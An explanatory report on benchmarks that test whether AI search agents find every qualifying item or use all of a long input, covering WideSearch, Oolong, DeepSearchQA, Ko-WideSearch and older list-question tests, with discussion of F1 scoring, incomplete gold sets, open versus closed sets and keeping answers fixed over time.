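# Benchmarks that test whether AI agents find every item or use all of a long input

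## What it means to test for completeness

An exhaustive task is one that a person or an AI system can answer correctly only by finding or counting every item that qualifies. Such tasks are common in ordinary work. *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a financial analyst who needs all the companies in a sector that meet certain revenue and growth criteria, and a job seeker who wants every vacancy that fits a role, location and level of experience. Researchers have begun to build standard tests of how well AI systems do such tasks.

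One task in *Ko-WideSearch* (Jeong, 2026), a collection of Korean web-search tasks, requires the AI system to list every low-cost airline flying in Korea as of June 2026, with each airline's parent company, launch year, main hub and current number of aircraft. The correct answer is a table with nine rows. An answer is wrong if it leaves out an airline, such as Aero K, or includes an invented tenth. The current fleet size does not appear next to the airline's name, so the system has to open further pages to complete each row.

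The other task needs no searching. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025), a test of reasoning over long texts, gives the system one document containing thousands of short texts and asks which label is the most common among them. In one version, the short texts are general-knowledge questions, and the six labels describe the kind of answer each question calls for, such as a location, a human being or a numeric value. A question about the highest waterfall in the United States, for example, belongs under "location". The labels do not appear in the document, so the system has to work out the right one for each question and then compare the totals. At one of the standard document lengths, its final answer of a word or two depends on about 3,000 of these judgements.

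### Models, agents and benchmarks

Both kinds of test are aimed at language models, which are computer programs that have learned from very large amounts of text how to respond to text with text. A language model processes its input as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can work with at once, including the user's question, any accompanying documents and what the model has written so far. In the label task, a general-knowledge question with its date and user number averages 39 tokens, so about 3,000 questions fit into 128,000 tokens. The transcript of one episode of a role-playing show, with four to five hours of play, averages 55,000 tokens. Nearly all the models that Bertsch and colleagues tested accept at least 200,000 tokens. A model has access to all of a document that fits into its window, but it may not use all of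 it.

The airline task calls for an agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can make plans to achieve goals, carry out tasks with several steps and uncertain outcomes, and interact with its environment, all with little or no human oversight. For web research, an agent is usually a language model with a few tools. The model writes a search query, and a search engine returns a short list of results. The model then picks a page to open, receives its text or an extract, and either searches again or writes its answer. In the simplest design, everything the tools return goes into the context window, so a long search gradually uses up the space the model needs to keep track of what it has already found.

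A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, so researchers can compare different systems on the same work. Scoring an exhaustive task requires a gold answer set, a reference list or table that the benchmark's builders treat as correct and complete. One task in WideSearch is to list every concert on Taylor Swift's tours from January 2010 to May 2025, with the date, tour name, country, city and venue, and its gold table has 533 rows. The people or programs that compile these tables can overlook items. A score measures how well an answer matches the gold set, which shows how well it matches the world only to the extent that the gold set is right.

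### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose a gold set contains ten items, and an agent returns eight items, seven of which are in the gold set. Precision is the share of the agent's items that are right, which is 7/8 because the agent included one wrong item. Recall is the share of the gold items that the agent found, which is 7/10 because it missed three.

Researchers often want a single number, and the usual choice is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

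F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For lists, F1 simplifies to twice the number of right items divided by the sum of the number of items returned and the number of gold items. In the example, this is 14/18, or about 0.78. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so an agent cannot get a high F1 by doing well on only one of them. The table below shows this for the same ten-item gold set.

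| Items returned | Right items | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| 9 | 9 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

An agent that returns one safe item gets an F1 of 0.18 despite its perfect precision, and so does an agent that returns everything it comes across, despite its perfect recall. An ordinary average would have given each of them 0.55. But the list in the bottom row, with one item missing, still scores 0.95, although it fails as an answer to a request for every item. Wong and colleagues therefore also apply a much stricter standard, under which an agent fails the whole task for a single omission, error or extra entry.

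Precision is also easier to check than recall. To check precision, a reader can look up each item in the answer. Checking recall requires a complete list, compiled independently, because the answer doesn't show which items are missing. Much of the work in building these benchmarks goes into compiling that list, and many of the disputes about the benchmarks are over the list.

### Three separate demands

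Exhaustive tasks can require a system to find the members of a set, fill in facts about each member, and combine many small judgements into one number. These demands often occur together, but it helps to distinguish them because a system can do well on one and badly on another.

Wong and colleagues call the two demands of building a table "entity set identification" and "attribute filling". In one of their sample questions, someone who wants to begin a master's degree in civil engineering in 2026 asks for the minimum grade average for admission at the Ivy League universities in the United States and the Group of Eight universities in Australia. Identifying the sixteen universities is quick, and nearly all the work lies in finding their admission requirements. For the job seeker, more of the work lies in finding the vacancies, which may be spread over a great many websites, because a posting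 will usually state the role and the location.

The set an agent must find can also be more complicated than a plain list. In one of Jeong's harder tasks, the agent has to name the winner in each of Korea's 17 metropolitan provinces and cities at both the 2018 and 2022 local elections, along with the winner's party, age and vote share, and the voter turnout. The answer has 34 rows, one for each province or city in each election, so an agent that misses a province altogether loses two rows. The results page gives the winners and their parties, but their ages are on other pages, so an agent could recover all 34 rows and still have much to look up.

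The label task is an example of the remaining demand, which this report calls long-input aggregation. It means answering a question that depends on many or all parts of a long text already in the model's input. Bertsch and colleagues break the process into finding the relevant parts of the text, classifying each part, and combining the results. They chose classifications that are easy one at a time, so that a wrong total would indicate trouble with the long text rather than with the individual judgements. They also use transcripts of the role-playing show and ask, for example, how many times a given character rolled the dice in an episode.

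Omissions are harder to see in aggregation than in a table. If a model forgets an airline, comparing its table with the gold table reveals the missing row. A model that skips 500 of the 3,000 questions in the label task may still name the most common label correctly if that label is far ahead of the others. If two labels are almost level, one misread question can change the answer. In both cases, the response doesn't show which questions the model skipped. Bertsch and colleagues also ask for the exact number of questions under a given label, which catches more omissions because an omission usually changes the number.

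A single request can involve all three demands. To say how many of Korea's low-cost airlines operate more than ten aircraft, an agent has to find the airlines, look up the size of each fleet and count those with more than ten. The answer is one number, and a mistake in any step could make it wrong.

### Closed and open sets

How confident we can be that an answer is complete depends on the set. A closed set has a fixed boundary. The teams that played in a league in a particular season are a closed set, because the league decided which teams took part and the season is over. Jeong's instructions for generating tasks require closed sets that are finite, officially bounded, and listed in full by an authoritative source. Other examples from the benchmark are the planets of the solar system and the award categories at one year's film awards.

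The wording of a question can help define which items belong in the answer. One of Jeong's tasks covers the candidates in four Korean presidential elections, but only those who received at least 1% of the vote, so it is clear whether to list minor candidates. The airline task limits its answer with a date, "as of June 2026". Without that date, an airline that began flying in July would make a correct answer incomplete, and every new aircraft would make one of the facts out of date.

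Open sets lack a boundary that anyone can readily check. For example, a minor artist's songs may be spread across albums, guest appearances on other people's records and tracks that exist only on a video site, with possibly no page that lists them all. In *Breaking the Evaluation Paradox*, Wu, Wen and colleagues (2026) attribute the difficulty of such sets to information scattered across many loosely connected sources and to the lack of a stopping rule, a test by which a searcher could decide that further search would find nothing new.

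Wu and colleagues illustrate this with the question of whether KAF, a virtual singer, has ever hosted a radio show and, if so, which show has the most episodes. One annotator concluded that KAF had never hosted one, while another found a series with a few episodes. A more systematic check later found several series with substantially more episodes. They attribute the disagreement to the task rather than to carelessness, since annotators face the same scattered sources as the agents and the same uncertainty about when to stop. Even a question with a short answer can require an exhaustive search.

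Whether a set is closed or open affects how an agent decides when to stop searching. An agent that has found 16 of Korea's 17 metropolitan provinces and cities can tell that one is missing. With an open set, such as a list of songs, an agent that has found 20 may be finished or only halfway, and it has to judge from the results of its recent searches whether to continue. Wu and colleagues think a test of exhaustive search should also measure this judgement. In their view, a good agent searches widely and systematically and has a realistic sense of how much it may still be missing.

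Open sets also create a problem for scoring. If the annotators missed a song, the gold set lacks it, and an agent that correctly finds it loses precision. Wu and colleagues call this the evaluation paradox, because judging completeness requires a complete reference list, and nobody can produce one for the tasks that most need an exhaustive search. They consider the hand-compiled answers in existing benchmarks, including WideSearch, incomplete. Wong and colleagues restrict themselves to stable, publicly available facts, and had several annotators search repeatedly and check one another's results. The criticism seems much stronger for song lists than for the admission requirements of sixteen named universities. Many tasks fall between those two. The concert task, for instance, gives exact dates for the period, but someone compiling the table still has to decide whether a cancelled show counts.

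### Why completeness is different from difficulty

A task can be hard because one of its steps is hard or because it has a great many easy steps. Wong and colleagues write that someone searching for an obscure fact might say "I can't find it", while someone doing a WideSearch task might say "I could do it, but the sheer volume is overwhelming". The project's website describes many such tasks as "not hard, just huge". When people worked through 100 of the tasks, they spent an average of 2.33 hours and consulted an average of about 44 web pages on each one.

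Easy steps can add up to a task that people and machines seldom complete without error, because each step is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose an agent gets each cell of a table right 99% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. The airline table has 45 cells, counting the names, so the chance of a flawless table is 0.99 to the power of 45, or about 64%. The concert table has 533 rows and five columns, or 2,665 cells, and the chance of getting them all right is practically zero. Even with 99.9% accuracy per cell, it is only about 7%. To have an even chance of a perfect concert table, the agent could average no more than about one mistake in every 3,800 cells.

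Real mistakes are not independent, so these figures are only a rough guide. One web page may list an entire concert tour, so an agent can get a hundred rows right or wrong depending on whether it finds that page. At a given average accuracy, flawless tables are therefore more likely than calculated, and tables with mistakes tend to have more of them.

Someone looking for an obscure fact can often recognise the answer on finding it and stop. In an exhaustive task, finding a correct item gives little indication of whether others remain, and checking that nothing is missing can take as long as the original search.

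How much a small omission matters depends on what the answer is for. A job seeker who receives 49 of 50 suitable vacancies has lost very little. But when a company has to notify every customer affected by a faulty product, a customer left off the list will not hear about the fault.

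## Why most agent tests ask for one short answer, and what such a test leaves unmeasured

Most tests of web agents ask for one short answer, such as a name, a date or a number. Even the hardest recent search tests largely keep to this format, as Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues note in *DeepSearchQA* (2026), which introduces a benchmark that asks for complete lists. They consider the short-answer format a deliberate and highly effective choice, because it made grading cheap, automatic and objective, and let researchers study skills such as navigation and search strategy in isolation.

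### Why designers chose single answers

SimpleQA, a test of how accurately language models answer factual questions from memory, is the plainest example of why tests ask for one short answer. A long response can contain dozens of factual claims, and someone would have to check each of them. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, avoided this by collecting 4,326 questions that each have a single, indisputable answer. Question writers could not ask "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?", because "Chicago" and "the law firm Sidley & Austin" are both correct, so they had to ask for the city or the company. A language model then compares each response with the reference answer. When Wei and colleagues read 300 of its grades, they disagreed with two. They acknowledged that the test leaves open whether a model that gives accurate short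 answers also gives accurate long ones.

Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) built *GAIA* to test assistants that can browse the web, read files and run code. They argue that human grading becomes less feasible as tasks grow more complex, and they think a judge model, a language model that grades answers, cannot properly assess a newer model that is stronger than itself. They therefore looked for tasks that take many steps but end in an answer that is easy to check. They compare this to proof of work, in which a computer has to solve a laborious problem but others can verify the solution quickly. One of GAIA's easier questions asks how many people enrolled in a particular clinical trial on acne. The assistant has to find the right record on a government website, but a program can grade the answer, 90, by a near-exact match.

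BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions that OpenAI published in 2025. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes the questions as deliberately hard for both people and language models, with concise answers that a grader can match easily. For example, a question may give five characteristics of an unnamed person, and the agent must identify the person who fits all five.

Single-answer questions still take work to write. Two extra annotators independently answered each GAIA question, and only 68% of the questions were sound as first written. Mialon and colleagues estimate that each question took about two hours of annotator time in total. Certifying that a list is complete takes far more work, as Jeong found when building Korean tables.

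### Needle-in-a-haystack tests

The needle-in-a-haystack test is a close equivalent for long inputs. The tester inserts one sentence, the needle, into a long and mostly unrelated text and asks a question that only this sentence answers. By varying the length of the text and the position of the needle, the tester can find where in its input a model can still retrieve a fact. Because the tester wrote the needle and knows the correct answer, grading is again a simple match.

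A model can pass such a test by finding one passage and ignoring everything else. A model that can retrieve sentences from nine tenths of a text but overlooks the rest will pass 90% of tests that place the needle at random. If it had to count the questions under one label in the 3,000-question document described earlier, it would overlook about 300 questions and almost certainly give the wrong number. The wording of a needle question also helps the model locate the relevant sentence, but a question's wording gives no such help when every passage matters.

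### What an agent can skip

The designers of a single-answer test make sure that only one item fits, so an agent that always stops at the first match can get full marks. The same agent would return only one vacancy to the job seeker who wants every suitable one.

Single-answer grading also gives a model no reason to name further candidates. One SimpleQA question asks which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst, and the grading instructions count "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" as incorrect. That is fair when a question has one answer, but Wei and colleagues also had to treat questions with several right answers as defects. Their example asks what year John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was shown at the Pacific National Exhibition, and it was shown in both 2014 and 2015. In a test that asks for every answer, this would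 be an ordinary question with two items to find.

SimpleQA also has an F-score, but Wei and colleagues calculate it over questions, so the name can mislead readers who expect it to measure whether an answer lists every item. It is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. A model that attempts half the questions and gets them all right scores 0.67, and none of its answers had to list several items. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a cleaned-up version with 1,000 questions, reports an F1 of 55.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which does not measure coverage either. Researchers still use this measure, for example in the evaluations for *Thomson* (2026).

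### When the search engine does the listing

Some single-answer questions that seem to require an exhaustive search can be narrowed to a few candidates with one query. Wu and colleagues give the example of finding a song by the singer Jay Chou that came out in 2003, is a ballad, lasts over four minutes and features piano. An agent can put all these conditions into one query instead of checking each of Chou's songs, because the search engine has already indexed them. Wu and colleagues conclude that tests like BrowseComp often measure how well an agent writes queries. They consider WideSearch more resistant to this shortcut, since a search engine rarely returns thousands of results on one page.

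An experiment by Chen and colleagues supports part of this argument. They took 830 BrowseComp questions and replaced the live web with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. They ran the same language models with each of two search tools, one that matches words and a newer one that also compares meanings. With the newer tool, accuracy rose from 14.6% to 35.4% for GPT-4.1 and from 55.9% to 70.1% for GPT-5. Because the models were the same, much of the score depended on the search tool.

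Even with the better search tool, GPT-5 still made about 22 searches per question, so the tool did not reduce the task to a single lookup. The argument that a BrowseComp score doesn't measure exhaustive search seems right, but it is too strong if it implies that the questions are easy once an agent finds the right query.

An agent that finds an official list of airlines should use it, as a good researcher would. But a right answer taken from such a list is weak evidence that the agent would find everything on a subject for which no list exists.

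### Whether training reinforces the preference

Some developers train search agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and is trained to repeat behaviour that earns a reward. Single answers suit this method because a program can check them. Agents trained this way might learn to stop searching early.

The nearest evidence comes from an older kind of training, in which models learned to reproduce example answers. In *QAMPARI*, Amouyal, Wolfson and colleagues (2022) tested models on questions with at least five answers each. They trained some models only on Natural Questions, a set of questions with single short answers, and others on list questions. One system scored an F1 of 20.8 on list questions after single-answer training and 31.0 after list training. With a different search tool, the scores were 8.4 and 32.8. Training on both kinds of question gave F1 scores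 of 30.5 and 32.4 on list questions, while results on single-answer questions stayed in line with earlier published ones.

Training only on single-answer questions left these models worse at lists, and adding list questions largely fixed the problem. Some of the gain may reflect practice with the style of the QAMPARI questions. The models also learned from examples rather than rewards, and they were much weaker than current agents, so the result makes the suspicion about reinforcement learning plausible but doesn't confirm it. Wu and colleagues suggested using their own exhaustive tasks for such training but had not tried it.

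### Short answers that depend on a full search

The best defence of the single-answer format is that some short answers, such as those to "which has the most?" or "how many?", require checking every item. One of GAIA's hardest questions shows a photograph of two astronauts and asks which member of one astronaut's NASA group spent the least time in space, among those who flew, and how many minutes that was. The answer, "White; 5876", is easy to grade, but an assistant has to look up every member of the group to be sure of it.

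An assistant can still be right without being sure. If it checks a random half of the group, it has about an even chance of including White and getting full marks. Someone may also have published a ranking, which would make the search unnecessary. Counting questions can have similar shortcuts. Chen and colleagues describe a question about how many publications an author has, where the author's own web page lists all seven.

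An agent can also find every item and still be marked wrong. Gupta and colleagues asked which EU country without a Mediterranean coast transported the least freight in 2022, among the countries that used all five of air, sea, inland waterway, rail and road. Google's Gemini Deep Research Agent correctly identified every eligible country. But it could not find exact freight figures for them, so it estimated the quantities, ranked the countries wrongly and gave the wrong answer.

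When a test asks only for a count, an agent's mistakes can cancel out. Suppose an agent has to say how many low-cost airlines fly in Korea, and the gold table lists nine. The agent misses Aero K but wrongly includes Korean Air, a full-service airline, so it still answers nine and earns full marks. If it had submitted the list, its precision, recall and F1 would each have been 8/9, or 0.89, and the list would have failed WideSearch's all-or-nothing standard.

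An agent could often give the right count from a wrong list. Suppose it has a 10% chance of missing each of the nine airlines and a 10% chance of wrongly including each of nine others. If these mistakes are independent, the agent produces a perfect list about 15% of the time (0.9 to the power of 18). It gives the right count about 33% of the time, because it often wrongly includes as many airlines as it misses. More than half of its correct counts therefore come from incorrect lists. With 100 right items and 100 tempting wrong ones, the count would still be right about 9% of the time, but the list would almost never be perfect.

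One remedy is to ask for the items along with the count. Another is to remove every clue that could lead an agent straight to the answer, as Wu and colleagues do in their hash-based test VERITAS.

### Earlier tests that asked for lists

List questions are older than today's agents. In 2001, the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of research competitions run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), included a list task. NIST's *List Task* gives the example "What are 9 novels written by John Updike?" Updike wrote more than twenty novels, so a system could stop at nine without finding them all.

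Voorhees's *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track* defines the correct answer to a list question as all the distinct answers in a fixed collection of news articles. For one question, systems had to list the countries where the comet Hale-Bopp was visible on its last return. NIST compiled each answer key by combining the correct answers from all the competing systems with those its own assessor had found while writing the question. The scores were precision, recall and F1, as in current tests. The best system had an average F1 of 0.62 on list questions and answered 77% of the single-answer questions correctly.

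Later researchers could not easily reuse these tests. According to NIST's *Question Answering Collections*, different systems very rarely return the same wording, and it is very hard to determine automatically whether a new wording is correct. NIST partly solved this for its main question-answering tasks by providing text patterns that a correct answer should match. The 2001 list task had no such patterns, because an assessor had to judge each list as a whole. Judge models have since made checking new wordings much easier to automate.

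In 2022, QAMPARI returned to list questions such as "Who was drafted by the Brooklyn Nets?" Amouyal and colleagues generated the questions from Wikipedia tables and Wikidata, a database of facts, and people checked the answers in the test set. The researchers note that list questions are rare in records of what people ask, and suggest that people mostly ask what existing technology can answer. If so, a test drawn from real queries will contain few list questions, no matter how useful complete lists would be.

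*QUEST* (Malaviya, Shaw and colleagues, 2023) combined Wikipedia categories into requests such as "Orchids of Indonesia and Malaysia but not Thailand". It limited each answer set to 20 items so that people could check them, which excluded the larger sets where omissions are most likely.

| Test | Collection searched | Answers per question | Best average F1 in the original report |
|---|---|---|---|
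| TREC 2004 list questions | News articles | 2 to 41, average 8.8 | 0.62 |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | At least 5, average 13 | 0.33 |
| QUEST | Wikipedia | Up to 20, average 10.5 | 0.19 |

The questions and systems differ, so the falling scores do not mean that systems became worse. Both newer tests also have gold sets that miss some correct answers. For QAMPARI, one author spent up to 12 minutes on each of 200 questions looking for more answers, and found some for 70% of the questions. Adding these answers raised the systems' precision but did not change their ranking. Malaviya and colleagues examined a sample of answers counted as wrong in QUEST and judged 28.8% of them to be right. Most of these had been counted as wrong because Wikipedia's categories left them out.

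The reasons these tests did not become standard for agents are partly inferred. QAMPARI and QUEST test systems that retrieve text from a fixed copy of Wikipedia, and in QUEST a single document has to settle whether an item belongs. Neither requires an agent to browse the web, and an agent that did so could find correct items that the gold sets lack. *Reproducing Complex Set-Compositional Information Retrieval* (2026) still uses QUEST for its original purpose, comparing retrieval systems. GAIA was designed as a web test that a program could grade quickly and reliably, so it asks for single answers.

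### A checklist for coverage

The following questions help determine whether a test measures coverage. The first matters most, because a test that doesn't lower the score for omissions cannot measure coverage.

1. **Does an omission lower the score?** Take the full set of items behind a correct answer, leave one out and score the result. Then swap a right item for a wrong one and score it again, in case the two mistakes cancel.
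2. **Can one page, passage or query supply the whole answer?** Mialon and colleagues checked for this by typing their questions into a search engine and reading the first page of results.
3. **Does the question state the number of items?** If it does, the agent does not have to judge when to stop.
4. **Does the agent have to submit the items themselves?** A total or a winner alone does not show which items the agent found.
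5. **Is F1 calculated over the items in each answer?** An F1 calculated over questions measures something else.
6. **What happens to a correct item that is missing from the gold set?** If it counts as an error, a low score may be the fault of the gold set.

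## Writing web tasks that require every item

The writer of a web task that requires every item must choose the set of items, the facts to collect about each one, and the date for which the answer must be correct. These choices often conflict. For example, people want lists of job vacancies, but these change daily, which makes answers hard to grade. The main benchmarks resolve this in different ways.

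### A question and an empty table

Each task in ByteDance's WideSearch consists of a question and a schema, the set of column headings for the answer table. The schema specifies what a complete entry must contain. For example, the schema for the question about civil engineering degrees includes a column for the minimum grade average, so every agent has to look for the same fact. If the question had asked only for "admission requirements", one agent might have listed minimum grades and another language tests, and neither would have been clearly wrong.

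Wong and colleagues started with questions from real users, and annotators rewrote the vague ones. Six principles guided the selection. A task must require extensive searching across many items. Its answer must stay the same over time and across countries and political viewpoints, and anyone must be able to check its facts. The information must be on the public web, but a model should not be able to supply it from memory. Together, the tasks must cover many industries.

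Requiring stable answers excludes much of what people need. It rules out Wong and colleagues' own example of the job seeker, because vacancies open and close every day.

They also removed tasks that were too easy. They discarded any question that at least one of several powerful models answered completely and correctly without search tools. They then dropped any task that an annotator finished in under 10 minutes or with fewer than 10 web pages. Either filter can miss an easy task. If a model remembers only 500 rows of a 533-row table, its answer is incomplete, so the task stays in and the model can earn partial credit from memory. The page counts include pages that annotators opened only to double-check a fact, so a task whose whole table is on one official page could still meet the 10-page minimum.

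This left 200 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese. The English answers average about 939 data points, or table cells, and the Chinese ones about 2,001. A few very large tables raise these averages. Of the 100 English tables, 79 have fewer than about 1,000 data points, while three have more than 5,000. In the timing study, which covered 50 tasks in each language, people spent an average of 2.29 hours and used 39 pages on an English task, compared with 2.37 hours and 49 pages on a Chinese one. If those tasks are typical, collecting twice as much data took hardly any longer, presumably because one page often fills many cells, so the size of a table is a poor guide to how much searching it needs.

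Much of the wording in the Taylor Swift task defines exactly what the table should include. The question requires a separate row for each show and forbids date ranges. Without that rule, an agent could combine three nights at one stadium into a single row, making the table much shorter but equally accurate. The gold table begins in Brisbane on 4 February 2010 and ends in Vancouver on 8 December 2024, so the last tour finished well before the period ended in May 2025.

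The date is the key column, which identifies each row. If an agent lists a concert on 6 February 2010, the scoring program finds the gold row with that date and compares the tour, country, city and venue. The city could not serve as the key because many cities had several concerts. The date works as long as Swift never gave two concerts on one day. An agent that gets a date wrong makes two errors, because it misses a gold row and adds a row that matches nothing.

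### Chains of conditions

DeepSearchQA, from Google DeepMind, has 900 prompts in 17 fields, including health, finance and travel. About 65% have a set of items as the answer, and the rest have a single answer. Most of the sets are small. Among the first 100 prompts in the published file, 63 have set answers, with a median of three items. Only a few of these sets have ten or more items, and one contains a single item. Testers are not supposed to tell the model which type of answer a prompt has, so an agent that has found one item has to work out whether there are more.

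Gupta and colleagues describe each task as a chain in which later steps depend on earlier ones. In one prompt, someone planning a case study on vaccination wants a complete list of countries that had between 1 and 2 million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 years and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85%, according to World Bank data from 2023. An agent can start with the population figures for every country and keep the countries in that range. It can then remove countries with a lower life expectancy, followed by those whose immunisation rate is too low or missing for 2023.

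The final list will be much shorter than the list of countries the agent has to consider. Wu and colleagues argue that the difficulty of a search depends on the number of candidates, and that listing them becomes the main obstacle when that number is huge. Here the candidates are the world's countries, which the World Bank already lists. The prompt therefore tests whether an agent can combine three sets of figures without missing a country, and barely tests its ability to find candidates.

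Order doesn't matter in the vaccination task, and one misread figure adds or removes one country. An error can have a larger effect in another prompt, where each step depends on the one before. Someone moving house wants UK cities with an average house price below £200,000, then the five English ones with the most green space, then the three of those with the highest employment, and finally only those without a clean air zone. If the agent overlooks one of the five greenest affordable cities at the start, the sixth moves into the top five, and the final list may both lack a correct city and include a wrong one. Since that list has at most three cities, it is hard to tell from the answer alone where the agent went wrong.

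### Wider tables and two-part keys

Jeong used language models to generate the 228 tables of Ko-WideSearch, which made it possible to set their difficulty in advance. Difficulty depends on the number of columns and on whether a row needs a two-part key, such as a team and a season together. Easy tables have neither many columns nor a two-part key, medium tables have one of the two, and hard tables have both.

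| Difficulty | Tables | Median columns | Median rows | Share with a two-part key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 116 | 3 | 14 | 0% |
| Medium | 67 | 5 | 16 | 30% |
| Hard | 45 | 7 | 21 | 100% |

The task on Korea's local elections shows how a two-part key works. Its table has 34 rows, one for each of 17 provinces in each of two elections. The key combines province and year because Seoul, for example, has one row for 2018 and another for 2022, and the scoring program has to match each winner to the right one. Each row has five more columns, so the agent has 170 cells to fill. Omissions tend to come in blocks. For example, an agent that forgets one election leaves out 17 rows, or half the table.

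The grid also makes the rows easier to find. The question gives the number of provinces and names both elections, so an agent can write down all 34 keys before it searches and never has to judge whether the list is complete. The task on presidential candidates with at least 1% of the vote covers four elections and has 15 rows, but the agent has to find out how many candidates qualified in each election. An uneven set like this is better for testing whether an agent can find the rows as well as fill them in. Two-thirds of the hard tables are about sports seasons, which Jeong describes as easy to list systematically.

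Jeong also separates single-page tables, where one web page holds every row and column, from cross-source tables, where at least one column requires other pages. The election table is cross-source because the results page lacks the winners' ages. The benchmark has 27 single-page tables and 201 cross-source ones. A language model that sorted them from the questions alone was right only about 72% of the time, so Jeong had an agent open the best list page for each table and check which columns were there. A task writer has to check the page too, since the wording of a question doesn't reveal what a particular page contains. All 27 single-page tables are also easy, so a comparison between the two types partly reflects other differences in difficulty.

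The instructions for generating tasks set a target of 8 to 40 rows and call for a narrower question if the set is larger. This keeps the tables small enough to check, but it excludes sets as large as the 533-row concert list.

### Adding depth to breadth

*DeepWideSearch* (Lan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) makes the items harder to find. It converts existing tests into 220 questions that combine a hard search with a large table. For 85 of them, the researchers took a single-answer question and added a request for a table about the answer. One question describes an unnamed Chinese athlete who was the first in his discipline to defend a title at a major competition. The agent has to work out that he is the badminton player Lin Dan and then list his competition results from 2010 to 2020.

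The other 135 started as WideSearch tasks. Lan and colleagues replaced a name in the question with a description that takes at least one more search to decode, and kept the original gold table. Identifying the main subject takes an average of 4.21 search steps across their benchmark, compared with 1.24 in WideSearch.

In the concert task, an agent can make mistakes anywhere in the table and still get most of it right. But an agent that mistakes Lin Dan for another player can get almost every row wrong, even if it collects all of the other player's results correctly. Lan and colleagues therefore also report how often an agent identifies the right subject. Without that figure, readers can tell little about coverage from a low table score.

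The extra searching also comes mostly at the start. Lan and colleagues introduce their benchmark with a different kind of task, which is to find the ten Chinese electric-car makers with the fastest monthly sales growth in August 2025 and the three best-selling new models of each. An agent has to investigate every maker to know whether it belongs in the top ten. Neither conversion method reliably produces that kind of question, because both disguise a subject that the rest of the question depends on.

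*GISA* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to requiring research on every item. Its annotators browsed news sites and reference works, noted the questions that occurred to them, and turned these into 373 tasks. They then searched briefly to check that no single web page already gave the full answer. One task requires a table of all South Korean presidents that states whether each declared martial law, rather than just the number of presidents, which a search engine may display directly. The names are easy to find, but the agent has to look into each president's record. The annotators' search guards against ready-made lists more directly than WideSearch's minimum of 10 pages, although a brief search can also miss a list.

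### Realism and size

The table compares the five designs. The sizes are in different units, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical answer | Origin of the questions | How dates are handled | Exposure of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideSearch | 200 | Mean of 939 cells in English, 2,001 in Chinese | Real user queries, rewritten | Stable facts | Public |
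| DeepSearchQA | 900 | Sets with a median of 3 items in the first 100 prompts | Expert annotators | Fixed dates or fixed sources | Public |
| Ko-WideSearch | 228 | Mean of 19 rows and 64 cells besides the keys | Language models | "As of" dates for changing facts | On request, apart from samples |
| DeepWideSearch | 220 | Mean of 414 units of information | Earlier benchmarks, converted | Fixed dates | Public |
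| GISA | 373 | Mean of 46 items for tables, 17 for sets | Annotators' own browsing | Stable and live questions | Live answers change monthly |

Published sizes for the same benchmark can differ. Lan and colleagues give WideSearch an average of 451 units of information per table, while Wong and colleagues' own figures work out to an average of about 1,470. The two groups may be counting different things, so comparing benchmark sizes requires a common unit.

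WideSearch is arguably the most realistic, because its tasks began as questions people had asked. DeepSearchQA's prompts vary in realism. The request from the person moving house is plausible, but another prompt identifies a scientific article only by its journal, volume and first page, then asks for a list of surnames that appear in an earlier work by the article's first two authors. Jeong's pipeline rewrites each generated question as a request from a person with a reason to ask, which makes it sound more natural but doesn't show that anyone wants the table. Zhu and colleagues object that questions built backwards from a chosen answer often don't reflect real needs. That objection applies to the disguised subjects in DeepWideSearch, since someone who wanted Lin Dan's results would name him. Artificial questions can still test coverage well, but results on them are weaker evidence of how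 useful an agent would be at work.

### Keeping the answer fixed

Time anchoring ties a question to a date or an unchanging source so that its answer stays the same. Gupta and colleagues aimed to do this for every prompt, for example by specifying a census. At least one prompt seems to lack an anchor. It concerns the last time a Republican won the election for governor of New York and gives no date, so another Republican win could change the answer.

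A date anchor keeps the answer fixed, but the evidence can still disappear. The airline task requires fleet sizes as of June 2026. An agent that attempts it in December may find newer numbers on the airlines' websites and need an archived page or a dated report instead. This makes the task harder for models tested later, even though its wording and gold table are the same. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that websites may change or vanish and that tests on the live web need periodic review. Tasks about finished events, such as past elections, have this problem much less.

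The alternative is to let answers change and keep updating the gold set. Zhu and colleagues classify 223 of their questions as stable, meaning that the answer should hold for at least three years, and 150 as live, with monthly updates. *LiveSearch* (2026), a test of financial search, uses relative dates in its questions, such as "the most recent trading day", and a program recalculates every answer daily from a financial data service. Each comparison has to record the question, the time and the gold answer at that moment, because a correct answer may be wrong the next day. This method works for facts that a database already holds, but a program could not recalculate a list that people had to piece together from dozens of websites.

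For some open sets, task writers can't compile a complete list even at the start. *Table-as-Search* (2026) includes such tasks, and its reference tables grow as experts verify new items found by several search systems. This lets task writers keep realistic open-ended questions, but an agent's recall can fall after the test if someone else finds another item.

### Leaked answers

If a gold table appears online, a model may learn it in training, or an agent may find it while searching during the test. Finding it during the test is especially damaging for exhaustive tasks, because a single page then supplies every row.

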